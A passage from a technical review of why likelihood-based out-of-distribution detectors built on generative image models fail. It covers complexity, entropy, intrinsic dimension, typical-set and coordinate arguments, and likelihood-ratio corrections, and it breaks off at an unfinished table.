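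The full formula can accommodate both results because it weights each direction of variation by the model's curvature. For a Gaussian fitted to the training data, the gap becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[D - \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{p^*}^{-1}\Sigma_q)\right]$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. The trace adds up the ratio of unseen variance to training variance in each direction. Photographs vary a lot in overall colour but little in the difference between neighbouring pixels. Single-colour images vary only in overall colour, so they score well. Even faint noise lowers the score, because it adds variation between neighbouring pixels, where photographs have hardly any.

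### Images that compress well

Serrà and colleagues wanted a measure of simplicity for single images. The ideal would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image, but it is uncomputable. A lossless compressor gives an upper bound, so they measured the compressed file size in bits per dimension, using PNG and two newer formats.

For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. For models trained on FashionMNIST it was between −0.75 and −0.78. The file size alone, with small files counted as normal, then gave much the same detector as the likelihood of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROCs:

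| Unseen collection | PixelCNN++ likelihood | PNG file size |
|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.483 |
| CelebA | 0.624 | 0.414 |
| Traffic signs | 0.599 | 0.357 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

PNG compression involves no training, yet it ranks SVHN against CIFAR-10 almost exactly as a neural network does. This is expected because a negative log-likelihood in bits is a compressed file size. Almost any compressor, whether designed by an engineer or learned by a network, needs few bits to encode a photograph with large flat areas.

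The two columns differ for faces and traffic signs. These images compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs, so they would score slightly higher if likelihood depended only on file size, but PixelCNN++ gives them somewhat lower likelihoods. The model has evidently learned something specific to CIFAR-10. The very high correlations are also partly due to the choice of collections, which range from single colours to pure noise.

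Serrà and colleagues averaged random noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels and enlarged the result to the original size. The likelihood rose with each increase in block size. But averaging over larger blocks also reduces the variance of the noise, so this experiment cannot distinguish the complexity explanation from the variance explanation. The results for the images of a single random colour do distinguish them, and they support the complexity explanation.

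### Entropy and mismatch

Complexity has a more exact counterpart for whole distributions. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, apply the identity behind maximum likelihood to data from an unseen distribution $Q$ instead of the training distribution $P$:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = H[Q] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The left-hand side is the average code length under the model. The entropy $H[Q]$ is the average code length under the best possible model of $Q$, and the divergence is the extra cost of using the wrong model. Inversion occurs when the total is smaller for $Q$ than for $P$. A perfect model of $P$ has no extra cost on its own data, so it still inverts whenever

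$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) < H[P] - H[Q]$$

A coin gives an example in which everything can be calculated. Suppose a model has learned perfectly that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and it then scores 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time:

| Coin | Entropy, bits | Mismatch, bits | Total under the model, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 60% heads | 971 | 0 | 971 |
| Unseen, 90% heads | 469 | 326 | 795 |

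The mismatch is large, but the unseen coin is so predictable that its sequences still average 176 bits higher in log-likelihood than the familiar coin's. These are probabilities of discrete sequences, so inversion is not limited to continuous densities. A sequence with about 900 heads is more likely than one with about 600, but there are so many fewer of them that the familiar coin would practically never produce one.

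Unseen inputs can have a higher average log-likelihood without most of them outscoring most familiar ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often an unseen input scores higher. If the average advantage is $\mu$ and the difference between the log-likelihoods of a random unseen input and a random familiar one has variance $\sigma^2$, the unseen input scores higher with a probability of at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example, $\mu$ is 1,152 and $\sigma^2$ is 1,632, so this probability is more than 99.8%.

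Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by changing it, which is what their noise experiment was for. They prove that with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the unseen data, the average log-likelihood of the training distribution exceeds that of the noisy data by at least

$$\frac{D}{2}\log\left(e^{2H[Q]/D} + 2\pi e\sigma^2\right) - H[P] - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The first term grows with the noise, so enough noise must restore the expected order. The experiment does not isolate the effect of entropy, because noise presumably also makes house numbers a worse match for a model of clean photographs. This mismatch can only help the detector, and the bound omits it. Kim and Yoon argue against the view that noise helps by destroying the content of the images. Collapsing an image to a constant also destroys its content, but it worsens the inversion.

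The main difficulty for the entropy account is the mismatch term, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. If no CIFAR-10 photograph could ever show a house number, the two distributions do not overlap and this term is infinite. A perfect model would then assign zero likelihood to every house number, however simple. Trained models do not do this, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. Their argument shows that an inversion does not prove a model is bad, but it does not show that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would produce one on SVHN.

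### High density with almost no probability

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) take the view that photographs and house numbers do not overlap, so they have to explain how a model that fits photographs well can assign high density to house numbers and still never generate one. They answer that probability is roughly density times volume, and the volume that house numbers occupy can be tiny.

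One measure of an image's simplicity is its local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary around that point. For example, a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even though it lies in three-dimensional space, and a thread has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Images probably lie close to such lower-dimensional surfaces, and simpler images can vary in fewer directions.

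Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar component is a thin sheet with width $\sigma$ in two directions and $\varepsilon$ in the third. The unseen component, far away, is a thin thread with width $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, and it has a tiny weight $\delta$. The peak densities are then in the ratio

$$\frac{p(\text{thread})}{p(\text{sheet})} \approx \frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

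With $\delta$ at one in a million and $\varepsilon$ at one ten-millionth of $\sigma$, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from it. If the unseen data lack $k$ directions instead of one, the ratio becomes $\delta(\sigma/\varepsilon)^k$. With a hundred missing directions and $\varepsilon$ a tenth of $\sigma$, a weight of $10^{-100}$ makes the densities equal. This is a geometric reason why the mixture in an earlier section could match Glow's score for house numbers with an SVHN component of weight $2^{-1020}$.

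The same reasoning explains why only simpler data can receive high densities with almost no loss of likelihood on real data. If the unseen data varied in more directions than the training data, a high density over them would fill a large volume and hold a lot of probability. The model would then generate such data, and its likelihood for real data would fall.

Kamkari and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from the trained models. Under a flow trained on FashionMNIST, the MNIST digits had higher likelihoods than clothing but lower intrinsic dimensions, as predicted. They also computed likelihoods for diffusion models, not just the denoising loss. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.064, almost the same as the flow's 0.063, and finer integration steps did not change which dataset had higher likelihoods.

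Low dimension makes an inversion easy but does not explain why a model would produce one. For that explanation, Kamkari and colleagues refer to the local regularities described in the previous section. The model must matter, because simple data do not always invert. Omniglot's handwritten characters gave an AUROC of 0.085 under the flow trained on clothing, but 0.952 under the diffusion model. The residual flow that Kim and Yoon used, which has no coupling layers, inverted on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.026, but reached 0.880 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

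Kamkari and colleagues found that their models almost always gave their own samples lower likelihoods than real images, whether those images resembled the training data or came from unseen categories. A perfect model would not do this, because its samples would have the same distribution of likelihoods as real data. For flows, they suggest an explanation that resembles the Gaussian example. Generated images start from latent values with a standard deviation of 1, while real images of any kind, with their smooth areas and clean edges, map to many latent values much closer to zero. Real photographs would then correspond to the narrow data in that example, and house numbers would be narrower still. They have no such explanation for diffusion models.

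### Denoising error inverts too

A detector based on denoising error never computes a density, but simplicity affects it in the same way. The decomposition by Javid and colleagues in the previous section splits the gap between unseen and training-type data into a difference in how easy the two are to denoise and a mismatch $M$. The proof is short:

1. For noisy data $x_t = \alpha_t x + \beta_t\epsilon$, the denoiser with the smallest squared error outputs the average of all clean inputs that could have produced $x_t$. Call this $D_p$ for the training distribution and $D_q$ for the unseen one.
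2. On unseen data, the error of $D_p$ is $x - D_p = (x - D_q) + (D_q - D_p)$.
3. The two parts are uncorrelated, because $x - D_q$ averages to zero for any given $x_t$. The expected squared error is therefore the sum of the two squared parts, and the second one is $M$.

An identity known as Tweedie's formula expresses each ideal denoiser through the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, which gives

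$$M = \mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim q_t}\left[\,\left\|\frac{\beta_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,\nabla\log\frac{q_t(x_t)}{p_t(x_t)}\right\|^2\,\right]$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the densities of the noisy training data and the noisy unseen data.

In the Gaussian example, suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both kinds of data. The ideal denoiser for the wide training data has an average squared error of 0.5 per value, while the ideal denoiser for the narrow, unseen data has an error of 0.2. Using the training denoiser on the unseen data adds a mismatch of 0.1125, which raises the error to 0.3125. The unseen data are still easier to denoise than the training data, because the mismatch offsets only 37.5% of their 0.3 advantage.

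Javid and colleagues measured the same split for trained networks, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as training data and SVHN as unseen data. They estimated the mismatch by comparing the training denoiser's outputs with those of a denoiser trained on SVHN. The mismatch offset 18% to 51% of SVHN's advantage, depending on the noise level. The estimated parts summed to within 8.3% of the observed gap, and within 1.3% at low noise, even though trained networks only approximate ideal denoisers. Low noise levels also seem to matter most for diffusion likelihoods. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that an image's complexity strongly affects the terms that low noise contributes to the likelihood bound.

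Another of their examples shows that unseen data can outscore the training data without having fewer dimensions. The training data lie on two parallel sheets, and the unseen data lie on a third sheet halfway between them. When the noise is large compared with the distance between the sheets, the denoiser cannot distinguish noisy points from the two training sheets, so it moves them towards the middle. The unseen data lie there, so the denoiser recovers them more accurately than the training data. The blended CIFAR-10 photographs in the previous section may be a similar case, since they also lie between familiar images.

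### A new category as complex as the old ones

Under each of these accounts, an unseen category loses its likelihood advantage when it is exactly as complex as the training data. If its covariance matches, the second-order gap is zero. If its entropy matches, the gap depends only on how mismatched each dataset is with the model, and the unseen data score lower as long as they fit the model worse. If its intrinsic dimension matches, the model can no longer confine a high density to a negligible volume. Javid and colleagues illustrate this for denoising with a Gaussian whose covariance is rotated, so that the unseen data vary as much as the training data but in different directions. Both datasets are equally easy to denoise, so only the mismatch separates their scores, and the detector ranks them correctly on average.

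If unseen images are about as complex as the training images, inversion should disappear, but detection will be good only if the mismatch between the model and the unseen images is large compared with the ordinary variation between images. The mismatch is probably small for objects photographed in the same way, because the same local regularities predict both the training images and the unseen ones. CIFAR-100 is the nearest available test for a CIFAR-10 model. In Serrà and colleagues' experiments, PNG file size had an AUROC of 0.483, so the two collections are about equally complex. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.526 with PixelCNN++ and 0.582 with Glow. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 6% of the unseen images with PixelCNN++ and 9% with Glow. Serrà and colleagues note that the two collections share some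 kinds of animals and vehicles, which may lower these figures a little.

Categories from the same source can differ in complexity. An aeroplane against a clear sky is presumably easier to predict than a frog among leaves. A model trained without aeroplanes might therefore give them higher likelihoods than its training classes, while a model trained without frogs might give them lower likelihoods and so appear to detect them. Much of this difference would come from the backgrounds, and it would remain if both classes had been in the training data.

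## Whether density is the right quantity to threshold

If the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at a picture of a house number, the first premise of the density argument fails, and if it is high, the second fails. The true density is unknown, so we can't tell which premise is wrong. Some critics think the argument has a deeper fault, because a density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data and contains no information about where unseen inputs lie.

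### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the detection failures to errors in the models. They would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples, so its true density under that distribution should be zero. With a correct model, a likelihood threshold would perfectly separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

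A model can wrongly give unseen images higher likelihood than familiar ones and still rarely generate them. Zhang and colleagues use a counting example to show this, in response to the objection that image models don't seem to generate house numbers. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and an unseen category consists of 10,000 other images. A model moves 1% of its probability to the unseen images. Each of them now has a probability of $10^{-6}$, slightly more than the $0.99\times10^{-6}$ left for each familiar image, while the log-likelihood of real data falls by only 0.01 nats. If the unseen category has just 100 images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the log-likelihood falls by only 0.0001 nats. The mixture of photographs with a trace of house numbers, described earlier, works the same way. Zhang and colleagues think real collections may differ in size like this,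 because far more combinations of pixels make a textured picture than a smooth one.

Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST clothing while lowering that of MNIST digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing test images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. So two models can fit clothing almost equally well even though one usually gives digits a higher likelihood than clothing and the other gives them a lower one. The result can't show which model is closer to the true distribution, and the one that accepts digits fits clothing slightly better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of no overlap between the two distributions is untestable.

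### The typical-set reply

Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) proposed accepting an input only if it lies in the model's typical set. The best argument for this is the high-dimensional Gaussian in the previous section, where unfamiliar points near the centre have higher likelihood than genuine samples even though the model matches the data distribution exactly. A detector that rejects unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones catches these points. Images of house numbers, to which image models assign high likelihood but which they never seem to generate, may be a similar case.

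Their test takes a batch of $M$ inputs and compares its average negative log-likelihood with the training average $\hat H$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\,-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m) - \hat H\,\right|$$

The test rejects a batch if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds the 99th percentile of its values on batches of held-out legitimate data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each contained 150 images. A safeguard for a classifier usually has to judge one input at a time.

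The test's success on SVHN doesn't favour either explanation. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the test would also catch house numbers if the model wrongly gave them a high density, because their likelihoods would still be unusual. They also note that Nalisnick and colleagues discuss the typical set of the *model*, while later researchers applied the idea to the data distribution. House numbers can lie outside the model's typical set even when the model gives them far too high a density. The two sides disagree only about whether the data distribution itself is dense at house numbers.

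Zhang and colleagues dispute this stronger claim because no test can separate overlapping distributions without error. This is true, but the error may be negligible. The two Gaussians in the previous section overlap everywhere, yet a suitable threshold on distance from the centre separates them with error rates below $10^{-100}$.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that when the in- and out-distributions overlap, a wrong model could detect better than a perfect one. To show this, they treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected celebrity faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. They see this as a reason to doubt the typical-set hypothesis. The result is odd but not contradictory, and nothing rules it out for real data.

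Their third objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Consider 100 independent coins that each land heads with probability 75%. The typical set consists of sequences with about 75 heads, so it excludes the sequence of 100 heads. But the all-heads sequence has probability $3.2\times10^{-13}$, compared with only $3.8\times10^{-25}$ for any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of the 75-head sequences with the all-heads sequence therefore gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. Nalisnick and colleagues concede in a footnote that the typical set isn't the smallest set with high probability.

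A defender can reply that detectors have to catch sources of data, not single sequences. A faulty source might well produce 95 or more heads every time. The familiar coins do this about once in 8.5 million attempts, so rejecting all such sequences causes almost no false alarms. Few faults would produce one particular arbitrary sequence with 75 heads. This reply seems good, but it relies on a belief about which faults are plausible.

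Li and colleagues show that whether a point counts as typical also depends on the statistic used. In a 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian, the centre is extremely atypical when measured by distance from the centre, but perfectly typical when measured by the average of its values, which is zero. The point where every value is 1 has a typical distance, but its average is 55 standard deviations from the expected value. A typicality test based on the Gaussian's log-density would accept this point, because the log-density depends only on distance.

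### Could CIFAR-10 contain a house number?

The estimation-error account depends on the true density being zero at house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere.

Noise alone would not make that density high, though. Suppose every pixel value has noise with a standard deviation of one grey level, and a house number differs from every noise-free CIFAR-10 picture by at least two grey levels per value (as a root mean square). With $D = 3072$, the squared distance is at least $4D$, so the density is at most

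$$(2\pi)^{-D/2}\,e^{-4D/2}$$

This corresponds to at least 4.2 bits per dimension, which is a lower likelihood than the average of 3.46 bits per dimension that Glow gives photographs. The true density would be even lower for house numbers further away.

A rare mistake in collecting the data would matter much more. If one picture in $10^{18}$ from the process behind CIFAR-10 were a house number like those in SVHN, perhaps because someone mislabelled it, a perfect density would give house numbers about 2.08 bits per dimension, by the same arithmetic as for the earlier mixture. That is still a far higher likelihood than photographs get.

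No collection of 50,000 images could show whether the share is $10^{-18}$ or zero. Either way, the training set would almost always be the same, and so would the trained model. But the model's high density at house numbers is an error if the share is zero and not if it is $10^{-18}$. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't correct such an error.

### Density changes with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density would be unreliable even if the model matched the true distribution exactly, and Duarte and colleagues repeat this conclusion in their review. An array of pixel values is one of many possible descriptions of an object. Converting it to another description with an invertible function loses no information, so a detector with unlimited data and capacity should give the same result for both. Unlike classifiers, density thresholds can't meet this requirement.

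One dimension is enough to show why. Let $F(x)$ be the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a value no greater than $x$, and use $u = F(x)$ as the new coordinate. The slope of $F$ is the density $p_X(x)$, so the change-of-variables formula gives

$$p_U(u) = \frac{p_X(x)}{F'(x)} = \frac{p_X(x)}{p_X(x)} = 1$$

Under a standard Gaussian, the point $x=0$ is about 3,000 times as dense as $x=4$. If we map each $x$ to $u=\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, the two points move to 0.5 and 0.99997, and both have density 1. The map is invertible, but a density threshold can no longer distinguish the points. A typicality test can't either, because every point now has exactly the average log-density. The same thing happens in higher dimensions if we transform each coordinate by its cumulative distribution function conditional on the coordinates before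 it.

Le Lan and Dinh prove two stronger results. Stretching a single dimension can give the points almost any ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can exchange the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that the data follow a standard Gaussian in some set of coordinates is therefore not enough to determine which points are anomalous.

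Zhang and colleagues reply that no such map can move a point from outside the distribution's support to inside it. This is correct, and Le Lan and Dinh assume a density that is positive everywhere. The coordinate objection therefore applies to small densities but not to a density of exactly zero.

How well a density-based detector works can depend on the choice of coordinates, so even natural coordinates may not work well enough. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested this for particle physics, where researchers search for new particles by flagging unusual collisions. In an artificial two-dimensional example, background events followed a standard Gaussian and signal events were shifted by 1 in each direction. A flow trained on the background detected the signal reasonably well. Detection failed after they mapped each coordinate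 through the cumulative distribution function. With the transformation $\tanh(x+2)$ instead, the detector discarded signal events more often than background events.

Kasieczka and colleagues also used simulated collisions that produce two jets, which are sprays of particles. Physicists describe jets by their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ or by the logarithms of the masses, and both choices are natural. Taking logarithms multiplies the density by $m_1m_2$. When the team selected the 1% most anomalous background events under each description, the two selections shared only about 20% of their events.

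Pixel values have a similar problem. Image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, where light intensity is roughly proportional to the stored value raised to the power 2.2. Consider two images with uniform stored brightness, one at 10% of the maximum and the other at 80%. Converting both to light intensity raises the density of the darker image relative to the brighter one by $1.2\log_2 8 = 3.6$ bits per dimension. This is over three times the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow.

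But coordinates can't be the whole explanation. PixelCNN gives an actual probability to each array of whole-number pixel values, and relabelling those values does not change the probability, yet PixelCNN still gives house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs. The DNA model also works with probabilities, and its likelihoods for known and new bacteria mostly overlap.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that their proof doesn't carry over directly to discrete data, but point out that someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same. This choice matters in an example from Li and colleagues, where a dataset has 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, with equal numbers of dogs and cats overall. A model of breeds makes a typical dog breed 100 times less likely than a typical cat breed, so dogs look anomalous. A model that only distinguishes dogs from cats gives both the same probability, which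 suits someone who wants to detect other animals.

Dividing $p(x)$ by the density of a stated reference distribution solves the coordinate problem mathematically. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Kasieczka and colleagues confirmed this with a classifier trained to distinguish pure background from a mixture containing 10% signal. Such a classifier estimates a ratio of densities, and theirs performed equally well in all the coordinates they tried. But someone has to choose the reference distribution, and that choice amounts to a guess about what the anomalies look like.

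### What a plain threshold assumes

Suppose a share $\pi$ of incoming inputs is OOD, with density $q(x)$, and the rest follow the training density $p(x)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x) + (1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

This probability depends on $x$ only through the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, and even a perfect model of the training data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues, who write the ratio as $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, conclude that a detector cannot determine from $p(x)$ alone how likely an input is to be OOD.

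A plain likelihood threshold gives the same ranking as the ratio if $q$ is constant. Using one therefore amounts to assuming that unseen inputs are spread evenly over all possible pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop interpreted his method this way, and Smyth explicitly assumed a flat density for unknown faults. A flat density may be reasonable for two sensor readings, but for images it describes random noise. Density models reject such noise almost perfectly, but unseen inputs such as house numbers and unfamiliar animals don't resemble it.

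Pang and Li (2022), in *On the Connection of Generative Models and Discriminative Models for Anomaly Detection*, give a two-dimensional example that doesn't depend on a badly fitting model. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to points in one dense and one sparse cluster. A normal-looking point in the sparse cluster had the same density, $e^{-6}$, as a point visibly outside the dense cluster. A threshold of $e^{-7}$ accepted many anomalies around the dense cluster, and a threshold of $e^{-4.3}$ rejected the whole sparse cluster. So the third premise of the density argument can fail even in two dimensions. If anomalies were spread evenly, the two points would be equally suspicious. The point outside the dense cluster looks more suspicious only if we expect anomalies to fall just outside clusters, and the density doesn't include that expectation.

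Zhang and colleagues prove that no score works for every possible $q$. A score reduces each input to one number, so it can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of that number the same. For example, suppose each point from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian is rotated about the centre onto the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal. The new data all lie on a line, but their distances from the centre have not changed, so their log-densities have the same distribution as before. Both a likelihood threshold and a typicality test therefore perform at chance. The theorem covers any score that isn't a complete description of the input, including scores that do not use a density model. A useful claim about a detector therefore has to specify which unseen inputs it is meant to catch.

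### When a worse fit detects better

Li and colleagues illustrate the missing half of the ratio with training data from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and OOD data from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean $\mu$. The best fit is $\mu=0$, but detection keeps improving as $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity. A model centred far to the left gives lower densities to points further right, where the OOD data are.

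In the last column of the table, the OOD data are centred at −2 instead, a case that Li and colleagues do not discuss.

| Model mean $\mu$ | Divergence from the truth, nats | AUROC, OOD data at 2 | AUROC, OOD data at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −10 | 50 | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The distorted models do better only if the OOD data lie on the expected side. An engineer who doesn't know which side they will lie on would do best with the accurate model. The example proves that a model with a worse fit can be a better detector, but it doesn't justify preferring bad density models in general.

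They found the same conflict in the features that a ResNet-50 classifier computes from ImageNet photographs. They fitted one Gaussian per class, with a covariance estimated from the data, and then gradually replaced this covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. They tested detection on ImageNet-OOD, which contains other object classes from the larger ImageNet collection and is closer to the problem of unseen categories than house numbers are. The likelihood of ordinary test images fell, but detection improved at every step. This is probably because the fitted covariance gives great weight to small deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary, and these directions may have little to do with new objects.

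The RealNVP flows described earlier are a less clear case. Their detection eventually worsened as their test likelihood improved. Both experiments compare imperfect models, so neither refutes the claim by Zhang and colleagues, which is about a perfect model. But the results are evidence against the hope that, in practice, improving test likelihood will eventually fix the detector.

### Compatible claims and an experiment for the rest

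Most of these claims are compatible. The impossibility theorem, the dependence on coordinates and the need for a ratio are mathematical results, and all three mean that a detector needs some assumption about unseen inputs. Zhang and colleagues assume that $q$ is zero wherever $p$ is positive. Under that assumption, accepting every input with positive density is the same as thresholding the ratio, and a perfect density model is enough. The typical-set and coordinate objections matter only if the true density at unseen inputs is above zero.

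The remaining dispute is about how much of a detector's failure comes from a badly estimated density and how much would remain with the exact one. Nobody knows the true density of real photographs, but a researcher could test this on an artificial distribution whose density is known. They could train a separate flow on each CIFAR-10 class, treat an equal mixture of nine of these flows as the true distribution, and draw the unseen images from the tenth, say the one for trucks. They would then train new density models on larger and larger samples from the mixture and compute the AUROC of three scores: the learned density, the exact density and the exact ratio.

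If the exact density does much better than the learned one, estimation error is the cause, and the first premise fails. Larger samples would show whether more data can correct it. If the exact ratio does much better than the exact density, thresholding density is itself the problem, and no amount of training would help. Images sampled from the flows would be cruder than real photographs, and the flows' densities are positive everywhere, so the experiment could not test cases where the density is exactly zero.

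Zhang and colleagues' experiment with celebrity faces already provides two of the three figures for one pair. The learned density detected faces slightly better than the exact density did, so estimation error did not hurt detection there. They could not compute the ratio because they had no exact density for the faces. Faces also come from a different source than the CIFAR-10 photographs, so a held-out class such as trucks would be a harder test.

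## Corrections to the score of a trained model

Many researchers have tried to fix density detectors by computing a different score from the same trained model. Every such score relies on an assumption about what unseen inputs look like, because no score can catch all of them. Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on pairs of unrelated datasets, such as photographs and house numbers, and nearly all of the corrections help in those tests. They help much less with new objects from the same source as the training data.

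### Comparing the model with a second one

A likelihood ratio compares the trained model $p$ with a reference model $p_0$:

$$\log \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

An input with a low value counts as OOD. Flat areas and other features that make an input easy to predict raise both terms, so their effects mostly cancel. The remainder depends on the choice of reference.

Ren and colleagues assume that each input has independent background and semantic parts, and that the original model and a reference model predict the background equally well. To get a reference that captures only the background, they train a second copy of the model on corrupted data, typically replacing 10% to 20% of the letters or pixel values with random ones. The corruption destroys patterns specific to the training classes but largely preserves overall statistics, such as the GC-content of DNA.

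On the genome benchmark, the ratio was roughly independent of GC-content, and the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 25% of the new bacteria, up from 12%. The unseen categories in this benchmark are real ones, and the ratio had a higher AUROC than every other method Ren and colleagues tested, including an ensemble of 20 classifiers at 0.695. It does worst on close relatives of known bacteria. Across the new classes, AUROC had a correlation of 0.57 with genetic distance from the training classes.

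The gains were much larger on unrelated image collections, where the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for telling clothing from digits and from 0.095 to 0.930 for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Ren and colleagues did not test new objects from the same source as the training images. They also used other OOD data to choose the corruption rate, although they showed that simulated data can be used instead. The clothing images with the lowest ratios were legitimate but unusual, such as striped dresses and sandals with high ropes, so a strict threshold would reject these first.

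Schirrmeister and colleagues use a reference model trained on a million varied pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. They assume that unseen inputs are ordinary images, which such a model predicts well. This general Glow model needs 3.41 bits per dimension to encode CIFAR-10 photographs, and only slightly fewer, 3.36, after further training on CIFAR-10. The likelihood ratio between the two versions therefore isolates about 150 bits per image out of more than 10,000.

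Because the difference is so small, the two models need the same architecture. When Schirrmeister and colleagues paired a CIFAR-10 Glow with a general PixelCNN++, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.166, compared with 0.939 when they paired it with a general Glow. PixelCNN++ improves on Glow more for photographs than for house numbers, and this effect was larger than the difference the score is meant to detect.

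They also tried the method on brain scans, with one type of MRI scan as training data and three others as OOD data. The likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.533. The ratio reached 0.683 with the general photograph model as reference and 0.783 with a model trained on all four scan types. The best reference had therefore already been trained on the types of scan that the detector had to flag as OOD, which is rarely possible when the categories are unknown.

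Serrà and colleagues avoid training a reference by using a file compressor:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the compressed size in bits per dimension, and an image with a high $S$ counts as OOD. A lossless compressor assigns a probability of $2^{-n}$ to an image that it stores in $n$ bits, so $S$ is also a likelihood ratio. The assumption is that the compressor is a neutral model of all images. The reported AUROC with Glow and a modern compressor is 0.950 for SVHN and 0.736 for CIFAR-100.

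These figures are too favourable, because Serrà and colleagues compared the unseen images with *training* photographs, which a model fits slightly better than new ones. Their score separated CIFAR-10's training photographs from its test photographs with an AUROC of 0.618, so part of the 0.736 is not due to new objects. The same problem affects their likelihood results quoted earlier, where Glow's AUROC of 0.582 for CIFAR-100 is only slightly above the 0.564 for CIFAR-10's own test photographs. When Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the method with test photographs and PNG compression, they got AUROCs of 0.754 for SVHN and 0.573 for CIFAR-100.

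Reruns from 2026 show that the correction can also make detection worse. Bomatter and colleagues applied it to continuous flows, which transform data by integrating a differential equation. For a flow trained on CelebA faces, the AUROC fell from 0.179 to 0.077 against SVHN house numbers and from 0.728 to 0.224 against CIFAR-10. The flow's advantage over PNG was larger on house numbers than on its training faces, so subtracting the file size made house numbers look even more familiar. Kim and Yoon found that the correction reduced the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.341 for a flow trained on MNIST digits and tested on clothing. A likelihood ratio scored even lower on that pair, at 0.087.

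### House numbers caught, new objects missed

The ratio with a general Glow shows how a correction can repair the famous failure and still be of little use against new objects. Suppose again that the scores are normally distributed with equal variance. An AUROC of $A$ then means that the average scores of legitimate and unseen inputs are

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$$

standard deviations apart, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate lies 1.645 standard deviations from the legitimate average, so it catches a share $\Phi(d - 1.645)$ of the unseen inputs.

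Schirrmeister and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.939 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers. This gives $d = 2.19$, and the detector catches 71% of the house numbers. For CIFAR-100 images they report an AUROC of 0.668, which gives $d = 0.61$, and the detector catches 15% of them. The table also includes this calculation for models trained on CIFAR-100.

| Trained on | Unseen | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio | Caught by likelihood | Caught by ratio |
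|---|---|---|---|---|---|
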